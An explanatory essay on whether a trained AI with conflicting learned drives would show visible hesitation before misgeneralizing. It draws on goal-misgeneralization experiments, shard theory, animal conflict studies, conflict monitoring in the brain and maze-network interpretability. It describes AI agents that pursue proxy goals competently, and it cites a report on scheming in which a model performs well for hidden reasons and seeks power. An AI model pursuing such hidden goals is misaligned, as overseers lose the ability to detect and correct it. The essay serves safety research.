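# Do Conflicting Learned Drives Make a Trained AI System Visibly Unstable?

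## The claim that mixed motives would show

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in situations unlike those it met in training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The failure can occur even when the reward is exactly right, because many different goals would have earned the same reward in training.

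In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a three-dimensional world, rewarding it for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. During training, a second bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered around obstacles while accumulating penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Anyone watching would know that something was wrong with the stuck agent, but the agent following the wrong bot looked as if it was doing its job.

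The worry is that a much more capable system might do the same where the stakes are higher. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formally defined this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If R is the intended reward, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when, in an unfamiliar situation, it earns little R but still acts capably, as though it were maximizing some other reward R′. They count the agent as acting capably if the path it took is more probable if it was pursuing some goal than if it was following a fixed, unoptimized rule. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the video game it uses, gives a shorter definition, in which the agent behaves like an R′-maximizer both in training and afterwards, while an R-maximizer would behave the same way only in training. Shah and colleagues define the failure without relying on rewards, and also require that the system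 still be capable of the intended task. The goal behind R′ is called the proxy goal, which produced rewarded behaviour in training but differs from what the designers intended.

In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, for instance, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless to it. More skill would not have helped. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans with a biased idea of what is good, predicting the effects of its actions more accurately can make matters worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

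These definitions exclude systems that break down or act at random. If two learned tendencies pulled an agent to a standstill, a researcher would probably classify the case as lost capability. Collections of goal-misgeneralization examples will therefore contain mostly confident agents, largely because of how the term is defined, so the agents' confidence is weak evidence that conflict never shows.

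The reply to the worry is that training may produce several drives rather than a single proxy. A drive is a learned tendency to push behaviour toward some outcome when certain features of the situation are present. In familiar situations, the drives would push toward the same behaviour or act at different times. New situations would combine features differently, so drives that had never been active together would conflict, causing visible hesitation, inconsistency or internal strain. An observer, or the system itself, could then treat the strain as a warning and stop.

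### Why training might leave several drives

The best-known case for several drives is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses a friend's smile to explain the mechanism. The smile triggers the brain's reward circuitry, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to go out that evening or to tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those where it led to reward before.

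David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, explains why many shards form instead of one mainly by how crudely the brain assigns credit. When a baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue, for example, the reward circuitry cannot single out the computation responsible, so it might strengthen everything that ran in the last thirty seconds and was not already running before that. Real-world tasks also come mixed together in changing combinations, so a different set of computations precedes each reward. Over enough rewards, every proxy that the brain can represent and that brings in a little extra reward gains some influence. Random jitters also get credit by accident, but because they don't predict reward, Udell expects them to survive only as tics. Udell thinks there is little support for the rival hypothesis that training settles on a single proxy more or less at random.

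Beren (2022), in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, restated shard theory in terms of neural networks. On this reading, a shard is a fairly independent subnetwork that implements one previously rewarded behaviour. It activates more strongly the more the present situation resembles those in which the behaviour was rewarded. The subnetworks then compete through a softmax, a standard function that turns raw scores into probabilities.

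Shard theorists have committed themselves to much less about how the competition between shards comes out. LawrenceC, in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given agent. Shard theorists describe active shards as "bidding" for plans, but LawrenceC could find no specific claim about how much weight each has or how the bids add up to an action. The reply needs such an account, because a theory of where drives come from can leave open whether anyone would notice them conflicting. Udell does go further, saying that the visible result depends on how well the shards negotiate. If they negotiate perfectly, the person's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one blended goal, but if they negotiate badly, it can look like someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar.

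This dispute rests on a disagreement about what advanced AI will be like. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether to expect ruthless, coherent optimization or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) develops this contrast as one between clean and messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has, in effect, a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. If the goal changes, the engine works as before. In a messy system, goal-directedness arises from a "tangled kludge" of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by local cues, and nobody can say exactly where a goal ends and a belief or skill begins.

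Carlsmith describes a spectrum between explicit reasoning and local rules, and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through a task they have never seen, but they also reach for a cookie without having decided to. Having to cope with very varied environments favours explicit reasoning, while having to act quickly in a narrow range of them favours local rules. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks minds with limited resources and experience will probably stay messy to some extent, including AI systems somewhat beyond human level.

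One of Carlsmith's examples comes close to supporting the claim that mixed motives would show. Bob, a soft-hearted animal rights advocate, takes a job on a factory farm so that he can donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred, equally able, loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob handles the animals less roughly and is distracted by his own horror. But Carlsmith adds that many people, such as spies inside governments they despise, perform well for reasons unrelated to the job. An agent with messy, conflicting impulses can also still seek power, as humans do.

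### Five steps from mixed drives to a warning

Getting from "the system is messy" to "the system will warn us" takes five steps, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. Several drives exist inside the one system. They might not. Beren describes a "one-big-circuit" alternative, on which each reward adjusts the whole network and no separable drives form. The evidence in 2022 was mixed: image-recognition networks looked tightly intertwined, researchers had isolated some circuits in language models, and almost nobody had studied the insides of a reasonably large network trained by reinforcement. Strict training could also weed drives out. *Scheming AIs* uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour short of maximum reward. With little slack, a model trained to help with science is unlikely to keep a separate drive of curiosity, since indulging it would sometimes cost reward.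 That doesn't rule out a wrong goal, though. If every gold thing in training is a coin, "get gold things" earns exactly as much as "get gold coins". Strict training may therefore leave the worst arrangement for the reply, a single proxy with no competitor.

2. The unfamiliar situation activates more than one drive. A new situation may contain the trigger for one drive and lack the trigger for the other. A dominant drive can also keep its rival out of play: in LawrenceC's example a "be healthy" shard steers a person away from the candy store, and the candy shard never comes on. Nor is it enough for a second tendency to exist somewhere in the system. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of a CoinRun agent that chose actions had learned one proxy and the part that estimated value had learned another, and the agent simply acted on the first.

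3. The active drives favour different actions. Often they won't, at least for a while. If the routes to two outcomes share their first half, there is nothing to decide until the fork, and the fork may lie close to the harm. Some actions also serve both drives well enough.

4. Arbitration leaves a trace. Arbitration is whatever process turns several competing drives into one action, and it could work smoothly. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with apples to eat, monsters to avoid and shields for protection. One agent saw only short training episodes, in which monsters were nearly always about. In longer episodes, with the monsters gone, it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples, and it settled somewhere between the intended behaviour and the fully misgeneralized one. A steady mixture of that sort gives an observer no hesitation to notice. (Whether more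 capable systems become better at settling such conflicts quietly is a dispute in its own right.) The trace also has to mean something. Hesitation that comes just as often from plain ignorance would make a poor alarm for conflict.

5. The trace comes before the harmful act, with time to use it. This fails if the computation that settles the contest is the same one that puts out the action. It fails too if the sign appears only when someone compares many runs, since an irreversible act happens once.

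The whole chain can be unlikely to hold even if each step is likely. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chain has about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative. The probabilities for real systems could be much higher or lower, and the steps will not always be equally doubtful.

Even the first step is hard to check from behaviour alone, because an observer can always invent another drive to explain a surprising move. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* proposes a test that a two-drive account could fail. There must be a consistent function from contexts to the strength of each drive's bid, and it must predict what the agent does. The function must also be shorter than a full record of the behaviour it explains, because a list of the agent's move in every possible situation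 would fit perfectly without explaining anything.

### What would count as instability

"Unstable" can refer to at least four different observations, and a system may show one of them without the others.

Vacillation means switching back and forth between courses of action, or between answers, within a single run. An observer can see it just by watching, but only by watching long enough for the system to change course and change back. An agent searching for something it has lost sight of may look much the same.

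Action entropy measures, in bits, how evenly a system spreads probability over its possible actions. With two actions, it runs from 0, when the system is certain to take one of them, to 1 bit, when the odds are even. To calculate it, an observer needs the probabilities, not just the action the system took. High entropy does not necessarily mean conflict. If two doors lead to the same room, an agent with no conflicting drives has no reason to prefer one.

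Run-to-run inconsistency means that the same system behaves differently when it meets the same situation again. It depends partly on a setting unrelated to drives. Developers can have a system choose its action at random, according to the probability it gives each one, or always take the most probable action. Under the second setting, a system that gives one action a 51% probability and another 49% takes the first every time, provided nothing else in the run is random.

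An internal conflict signal is a measurable pattern in a system's activations (the numbers its units pass to one another) that appears when incompatible responses are active together. It may exist even when behaviour looks smooth. It is the hardest sign of conflict to establish, because the observer needs access to the network's internals and some evidence that the pattern tracks conflict and not just difficulty.

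A supervisor might see none of the four signs in Bob on the factory farm. He turns up every day, does the same things in the same order, and is a bit slow.

A fifth kind of variation, which people could easily confuse with these, occurs between separately trained networks. Two networks of the same kind, trained from different seeds (the random starting points of training), may behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. In Shah and colleagues' general account of misgeneralization, two sets of parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, and random effects such as the initial parameters help determine which one the developer gets. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a network that always goes left and half produce one that always goes right. The networks are evenly split, but each one is completely consistent, so a developer who has only one of them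 cannot detect the disagreement from its behaviour.

### A model with two drives

A small model shows how a strong conflict can leave almost no mark on behaviour. Take a system with two possible actions, A and B, and two drives. One pushes toward A with strength a, the other toward B with strength b. The pushes play the part of logits, which *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) defines as a model's raw outputs before the softmax step. The softmax makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its push, so

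P(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Writing p for P(A), the action entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the two drives push with strengths of 5 and 4.5, the system takes action A 62% of the time, and the entropy is 0.96 bits, close to the maximum. An observer would see something near a coin toss. If both drives become ten times stronger, at 50 and 45, their ratio is still ten to nine, and the conflict has grown in any ordinary sense. But the difference between them has risen from 0.5 to 5, so the probability of A rises to 99.3% and the entropy drops to 0.06 bits.

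The table adds two systems with only one active drive. Its last column gives the chance that two independent draws from the same system differ, a rough measure of run-to-run inconsistency.

| Push toward A | Push toward B | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 62% | 0.96 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 0.96 | 47% |
| 50 | 45 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 1.3% |
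| 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 1.3% |

The first two rows match, and so do the last two, because only the difference a − b enters the formula. Opposing pushes of 50 and 45 give the same behaviour as a single drive of 5. A single drive of 0.5 looks as indecisive as two moderate opposing drives that differ by 0.5. In this model, an observer cannot tell which system is in conflict from its actions, or even from the probabilities behind them.

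The smaller of the two pushes would tell them apart, since it is 4.5 in the first row, 45 in the third and 0 in the other two. This is the best hope for an internal conflict signal, but it depends on the network computing the two pushes separately before combining them, which it may not do. Beren sketches a network that first works out which past situation the present one most resembles, then produces the single action that goes with it. In such a network, only interpretations of the situation could compete, so there would be no second push to measure by the time it produces an action.

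The formula also holds a and b fixed, as if the system chose only once and from one position. If each step toward one outcome instead weakens the drive toward it or strengthens the drive against it, the two drives can alternate in which is stronger. Even two strong drives could then produce visible vacillation.

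## Animals and people pulled two ways

Shard theory began as an account of human values, so animals and people are a natural place to look for visible conflict. The first step of the chain is fairly safe for them, because brains have separate circuits for separate drives. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, describe the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, as a set of segregated circuits, each producing fairly fixed behaviour aimed at a single goal, such as feeding, drinking or mating. Another region, the striatum, can be seen as a "parliament" that arbitrates between goals. They argue that having many imperfect goals protects an animal from overdoing any one of them, and they count addiction among the cases where the system gets stuck on one. But this protection comes from balance, which could work without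 the animal or anyone else noticing a conflict.

The best-documented kind of noticeable conflict arises when an animal both wants and fears the same place.

### Wanting and fearing the same place

In the 1940s the American psychologist Neal Miller proposed that an animal's tendency to approach a goal gets stronger as the animal gets nearer to it. The tendency to avoid a feared place has a steeper gradient, meaning it strengthens faster as the animal gets nearer. More hunger strengthens approach at every distance, more fear does the same for avoidance, and the animal follows whichever tendency is stronger where it stands. A hungry rat that has received shocks at its food should therefore run part of the way to it and stop.

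Judson Brown measured the two gradients in 1948. He put rats in a harness that let him record how hard they pulled. Some had learned to run down an alley to food, and others had received shocks at the end of it. Brown briefly held each rat back at a point near the end and at a point far from it. The food-trained rats pulled toward the end at both points, somewhat harder at the near one. The shock-trained rats pulled away hard at the near point and much less at the far one, as Miller's model required.

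Pulling is a better measure than stopping. Brown explains why in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), using the example of a dog on its way to a bone. If you grab the dog's collar and it stops, it may have been about to stop anyway, but if it keeps lunging against the collar, it was still trying to reach the bone.

In his harness experiment, Brown measured approach and avoidance in different rats, so no single rat was in conflict. He also measured at only two distances, which isn't enough to show whether a gradient is straight. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, a later study, timed 16 rats over successive segments of a 20-foot runway with sugar solution at the end, and found that the approach gradient was partly curved. Drawing the gradients as straight lines is a simplification, but it makes the mechanism easy to follow.

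Suppose that at distance x from the goal, an animal's approach tendency is 10 − 0.5x and its avoidance tendency is 14 − 1.5x. The net pull toward the goal is the difference, x − 4, so the animal approaches when x is greater than 4 and retreats when x is less than 4. It therefore hovers around x = 4, where both tendencies equal 8.

The softmax formula from the two-drive model adds some randomness to this. Here the animal takes steps of length 1 toward or away from the goal, and its two tendencies are the opposing pushes in the formula.

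| Distance from goal | Approach | Avoidance | Chance that the next step is toward the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 12% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 27% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 73% |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 88% |

In an alley 10 units long, an animal that starts at position 4 will take about 2,400 steps on average to reach the goal, so anyone watching would have plenty of time to notice.

Making both drives ten times stronger hid the conflict almost completely when the system chose only once, but it doesn't here. The tendencies become 100 − 5x and 140 − 15x, which still cross at 4. From 4 the animal is equally likely to step either way, but from 3 or 5 it now steps back to 4 more than 99.99% of the time. Action entropy at 3 and 5 is close to zero, so those steps look completely decided, yet the animal goes back and forth more or less forever.

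The animal hovers only if avoidance has the steeper line. If you swap the slopes, so that approach is 14 − 1.5x and avoidance is 10 − 0.5x, the lines still cross at 4 but the animal doesn't stay there. Approach is stronger once the animal steps closer, avoidance is stronger once it steps back, and the difference grows as it keeps moving in either direction.

The hovering also disappears if the animal is hungry enough. If approach rises to 15 − 0.5x while avoidance stays at 14 − 1.5x, approach is stronger everywhere. At the goal the two tendencies are 15 and 14, nearly double their strength at the old hovering point, so the conflict is worse by any ordinary standard. But an animal starting at x = 4 now reaches the goal without a single backward step about 82% of the time. An observer would usually get no warning before a very hungry rat reached the shock, although a moderately hungry one would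 give a long warning by hovering.

### Two attractions

Now suppose there is food at both ends of a line 10 units long, and the animal's tendency to approach each end is 10 − 0.5d at distance d from it. At the midpoint both tendencies are 7.5. One step to the left makes them 8 and 7, and another makes them 8.5 and 6.5. Each step toward one end strengthens its pull and weakens the other's, so the animal settles on one end. Under the same rule for choosing steps, it reaches an end in about 6.3 steps on average, when the fewest possible is 5. If both drives are ten times stronger, the average is almost exactly 5.

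So a conflict between attraction and avoidance can outlast one between two attractions, which can end almost at once. The difference comes from how the pulls change as the animal moves and has little to do with how intense the conflict is at the start. An animal can still switch between two attractions if getting one makes it less attractive, as eating does with food when the animal is also thirsty. Without an effect like this, an observer would see brief hesitation at most.

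This matters for the AI cases because many of the goals in the standard examples are attractions. The agent that gathered useless keys before opening its last chests had keys and chests to collect, and nothing in the maze both attracted and repelled it. On Miller's model, a conflict between two attractions doesn't produce lasting hesitation.

A standstill does not by itself prove that an animal has two active drives, so Brown suggested a test. The experimenter trains a cat to approach a white square at the end of an alley, separately trains it to avoid a black circle, and then puts the circle next to the square. If the cat stops short, the experimenter takes the circle away. If the cat then starts approaching again, the approach drive was there all along and the circle was blocking it. If it doesn't, the experimenter can't conclude much, because a weak approach drive might have died out in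 the meantime.

### Displacement activities

Conflict can also show in behaviour that serves neither drive. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, described male sticklebacks that met at the border of their territories, where each was inclined both to attack and to flee. They dug head-down in the sand instead, as they would when making a nest. Birds facing the same conflict may peck at the grass. Biologists call these displacement activities. One explanation is that attack and flight normally suppress minor behaviours such as digging or preening, and that when the two cancel each other out, the minor behaviours are no longer suppressed.

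An observer can spot an out-of-place action like this without waiting for the animal to change its mind and change it back, but the action doesn't always mean that the animal has conflicting drives. Animals also do it when they have only one drive and can't act on it. Hungry hens that find a familiar food dispenser blocked often start to pace and preen vigorously. A farmer who sees this can infer that something is frustrating the hens, but not that they want two incompatible things.

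Brown gives a similar warning about vigour. Chimpanzees that got water by pressing a plunger pressed harder when an experimenter turned the water off. Frustration may have caused this, or the chimpanzees may have learned earlier that a hard press brings water when a gentle one doesn't.

### Head-turning at choice points

Rats at a fork in a maze sometimes stop and look one way and then the other before they go. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the options in its head. *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) reviews the research on it. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, normally fire when a rat is in a particular place. In 2007, researchers discovered that while a rat pauses at a choice point, these cells fire in the order they would if it were going down one path and then the other,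 which gives the name some support.

Researchers can measure the behaviour from video. *Mice learn to avoid regret* describes the usual method, which adds up the size of every change in the animal's direction of movement, whether left or right, from when it enters the choice area until it decides. The total is higher when the animal hesitates than when it moves through smoothly.

Head-turning comes before the action and anyone can see it, as an observer would want in a sign of conflict, but what it indicates is less clear. Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, note that early theorists took it for a kind of exploration and later ones for a way of resolving conflict. In their task, rats chose between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one, and turned their heads more on laps where the delay had changed than on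 laps where it was stable.

The psychologist Edward Tolman saw head-turning in rats that faced hardly any conflict of drives. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* recounts that the rats had to choose between a black door with a reward behind it and a white door with nothing behind it. They wanted only the reward and didn't yet know where it was. The rats turned their heads more as they began to learn and less once their performance was steady, so at least part of the head-turning seems to be a sign of not knowing what to do.

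Visible deliberation can also fade quickly. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and procedural automation on a two-step task for rats*, had rats make two choices on each lap of a maze. At the first choice point, the rats turned their heads back and forth, a sign of deliberation, significantly more on 8 of the first 10 laps than on laps after the 50th. Head-turning between laps 10 and 50 did not differ significantly from the later laps.

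If hesitation fades with practice, it is a poor warning of misgeneralization, because a misgeneralizing system is usually carrying a well-practised behaviour into a new situation. At the second choice point, however, the rat's head-turning didn't fade with repetition, and it increased after the maze took the rat somewhere unexpected. Hasz and Redish suggest that the surprise may interrupt a habit, but the rat has to detect the change first. An agent that follows the wrong bot through a set of spheres may process the situation as the same one it met in training.

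People do something similar. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, volunteers moved through a virtual environment and accepted or skipped offers. They tended to pause longer, turn farther and change direction more on difficult offers, which were close to the point where they would switch from accepting to skipping. They did the same when they acted against their own preferences by skipping a good offer or accepting a bad one. This hesitation is the closest thing here to a visible sign before a mistake, but it is a tendency across many choices, and an observer would also see it before plenty of difficult choices that turned out fine.

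### Measuring conflict in the brain

A conflict signal could be useful even if outside observers can't see it, as long as something inside the animal can detect it. Brown and his colleague I. E. Farber proposed a version of this idea in 1951. In their theory, two incompatible tendencies active at once produce a state of frustration, which adds to the animal's overall level of drive and has internal cues that the animal can learn to respond to. But they treated this state as a hypothetical variable.

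Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, gave conflict a formula and a likely location. They define it as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. In their computer models, two responses are incompatible if the units that stand for them inhibit each other through a connection with a negative weight. The amount of conflict is

C = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

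where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. For a single pair, counted once, with a weight of −1, this is the product of the two activations. If only one unit is active, the conflict is zero, however active that unit is.

The two-drive model needed this kind of internal signal. If you treat the pushes in that model as activations, their products are 22.5 and 2,250 for the two systems with opposing drives, and 0 for the two with only one active drive.

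Much of the evidence comes from two laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in green letters. In the flanker task, they press one of two buttons depending on the middle letter of a row, and they are slower and make more mistakes when the surrounding letters are assigned to the other button, as in SSHSS. In both tasks, one feature of the display activates the right response while another activates the wrong one.

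Earlier brain-scanning studies had found that mismatched Stroop words produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Botvinick and colleagues took existing computer models of three tasks and, without changing their settings, added a single unit to each that calculated the conflict. In the Stroop model, the unit was most active for mismatched words. In the flanker model, it was more active on errors than on correct responses. The pattern matched the recordings from people.

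They also claim that when conflict is high, other brain regions use the signal to increase attention to the task, which reduces conflict on later trials. People do behave this way. After a row like SSHSS, they are less distracted by the outer letters on the next trial. When mismatched Stroop words are common, each one causes less interference. After a mistake, people slow down and become more accurate. The models produced the same three effects when the conflict unit was connected to the part of each model that directs attention or sets the balance between speed and accuracy.

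In the flanker model, though, conflict peaks too late to prevent errors. On correct trials it peaks before the response, but on errors it comes mostly afterwards. Errors begin when random noise gives the wrong response a head start, and it reaches the threshold while the model is still processing the letters. As processing continues, the right response becomes active too. Conflict starts to rise just before the error, but it peaks only afterwards, when both responses are strongly active.

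Recordings from people fit this. A brain wave called the error-related negativity usually begins at about the same time as the muscle activity of a wrong response and peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds later. Making people wait doesn't necessarily help an observer either. When people in one experiment had to wait two seconds before responding, their errors produced no such wave. Botvinick and colleagues think the competition between responses was already over by the time people acted.

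The anterior cingulate is also active when people have several equally good options but no conflict between motives, such as when they have to come up with a verb to go with "bell" and could say "ring" or "hear." Like head-turning in rats, this activity fades with practice. It disappeared once people had seen the same list of nouns several times, and it came back with a new list.

### Objections to the conflict account

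The formula mixes up how evenly matched the responses are with how active they are. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, a paper on how speakers catch their own mistakes, compares two responses that are both at 0.3 with two at 0.1 and 0.9. The first pair is evenly matched and the second has a clear winner, but the product is 0.09 for both. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier proposed multiplying entropy by average activation. If you turn the activations into probabilities by dividing each by their total, his measure gives 0.30 for the even pair and about 0.23 for the uneven one, which is at least the right order. Botvinick and colleagues knew of Berlyne's measure but avoided it because turning activations into probabilities takes extra assumptions.

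The timing of conflict is a problem for the theory as well as for its use as a warning. If conflict on correct trials peaks before the response, the brain wave that follows errors shouldn't follow correct responses, but a smaller version of it does. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, a 2022 review, says this timing makes the smaller wave harder for the conflict model to explain than it first seems.

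According to *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a 2021 review, researchers still disagree about whether the anterior cingulate responds to conflict or to something that usually goes with it, such as the time spent on a task or the likelihood of a mistake. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (2014) lists two alternatives to the conflict account, one in which the brain monitors errors themselves and another in which it evaluates how an action turned out.

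A 2025 study, *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, separated brain activity linked to the start of a response from activity linked to its end. Only errors produced reliable activity at the end, which the study interprets as the brain actively cancelling the movement. If that is right, a late signal could still be useful, but only for an action that takes time and can be cut short.

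These objections don't undermine the behavioural findings that people slow down when two responses compete and become more careful afterwards. But it is still unclear whether a signal for conflict itself causes these changes.

### What a trained network may lack

Animals have time between an impulse and an act. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, observe that harder decisions generally take longer. In their account, some of the time a decision takes goes into collecting more samples of evidence. A simple game-playing network does the same number of calculations for every move, easy or hard. It can't hesitate within a move, so any hesitation has to be spread over several moves.

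Vacillation also needs a state that lasts from one moment to the next and changes a little with each action. In Miller's model the rat's position is enough, so a network with no memory could also hover if its drives changed with distance as the rat's do. A system that gives one answer and stops has no such state. A language model that reasons in writing has a record of its earlier steps, which makes answer thrashing possible, where the model keeps switching between two answers.

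Finally, an animal may have a circuit that detects conflict and responds to it. In a network that ends in a softmax, the action probabilities depend only on the difference between the pushes, so training would have to give the network a reason to measure the strength of both, such as a reward for stopping to ask for help. Otherwise a researcher would have to add a conflict detector, as Botvinick and colleagues did. They knew which units represented incompatible responses because the models they borrowed had one labelled unit for each response. In a network that has learned its own representations, a researcher has to find the drives first.

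## A maze-solving network with two goals

The usual example of several drives in one network is a small neural network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it for their work on goal misgeneralization. In each training maze, they put cheese on a random free square in the 5×5 region at the top right. The mouse started at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time.

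The network has 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. It has no memory, so the same image always produces the same probabilities.

During training, heading for the top right always brought the mouse close to the cheese, but the mouse still had to find the exact square. In later tests, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right in others.

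Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15. The two networks with the smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top right. So even the first step of the chain, that several drives exist, depended on how much the cheese had moved in training.

### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network from the 5×5 condition. Alex Turner, one of shard theory's two originators, supervised the project, so the team was looking for several goals from the start.

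The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The same moves take the mouse toward both the cheese and the top-right corner until the two routes split, at a point the team calls the decision square. If the cheese is on the route to the corner, the mouse never has to choose between them, and the maze has no decision square.

The team ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. It then threw out the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back from the fitting. It used three distances:

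- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was shorter. Using them to predict the outcome reduces the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%, so the maze's layout affects which goal the mouse pursues. The remaining errors could come from features the team didn't include, or from chance, because the mouse's actions in these runs were sampled from the network's probabilities.

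The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. An earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), shows this effect in two mazes. The mouse takes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the top right in one maze, but won't go two squares out of its way in the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner. This is roughly what shard theory predicts, since the network had earned reward only for cheese near the corner.

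The third distance, measured in a straight line, is theoretically the most interesting. An agent that simply prefers its reward sooner should care how many steps away the cheese is, and cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. If straight-line distance also matters, the sight of nearby cheese seems to trigger a response. Turner proposed testing for this before the project began, and Mini and colleagues report that straight-line distance helps predict the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps.

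The evidence for it is weak, though. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Two of the team, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs and found that dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Turner said afterwards that he wouldn't have made the straight-line effect a headline result. The team also fitted the regression to 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks, including this one. Fewer steps to the cheese made the network more likely to reach it in all 13, but a shorter straight-line distance did so in only nine.

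Even a robust effect could come from a single, unusual goal. Peli and Alex describe one such agent, which gets some value on every turn for being near the top right and a fixed amount for standing on the cheese. It prefers value sooner and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. This agent could show the two best-supported effects without competing drives. Peli and Alex doubt that it would match the data in detail, but they hadn't tested it.

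### The search for the cheese drive

Behaviour alone can't show how many drives the network has, so the team also looked at its activations. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The team moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels matter by replacing their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while those from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often change the mouse's choice. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese locations differed and 11% of the time when they matched, so the channels carry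 mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

The difference looks much smaller when averaged over every square in a maze, but most squares are corridors, where there is little to decide. By this measure, replacements from random mazes shifted the action probabilities by 1.26%, and replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place shifted them by 0.88%.

The team also found that raising a single activation in one of the channels, out of 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that the network has other cheese-related circuits that the team didn't find.

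In another experiment, the team recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference a cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually headed for the top right instead, and it still moved competently.

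Two results count against the idea that subtracting the vector reduced the network's desire for cheese. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese any more than before, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Both results make sense if subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the rest of the network. Adding it would then only give the network information it already had.

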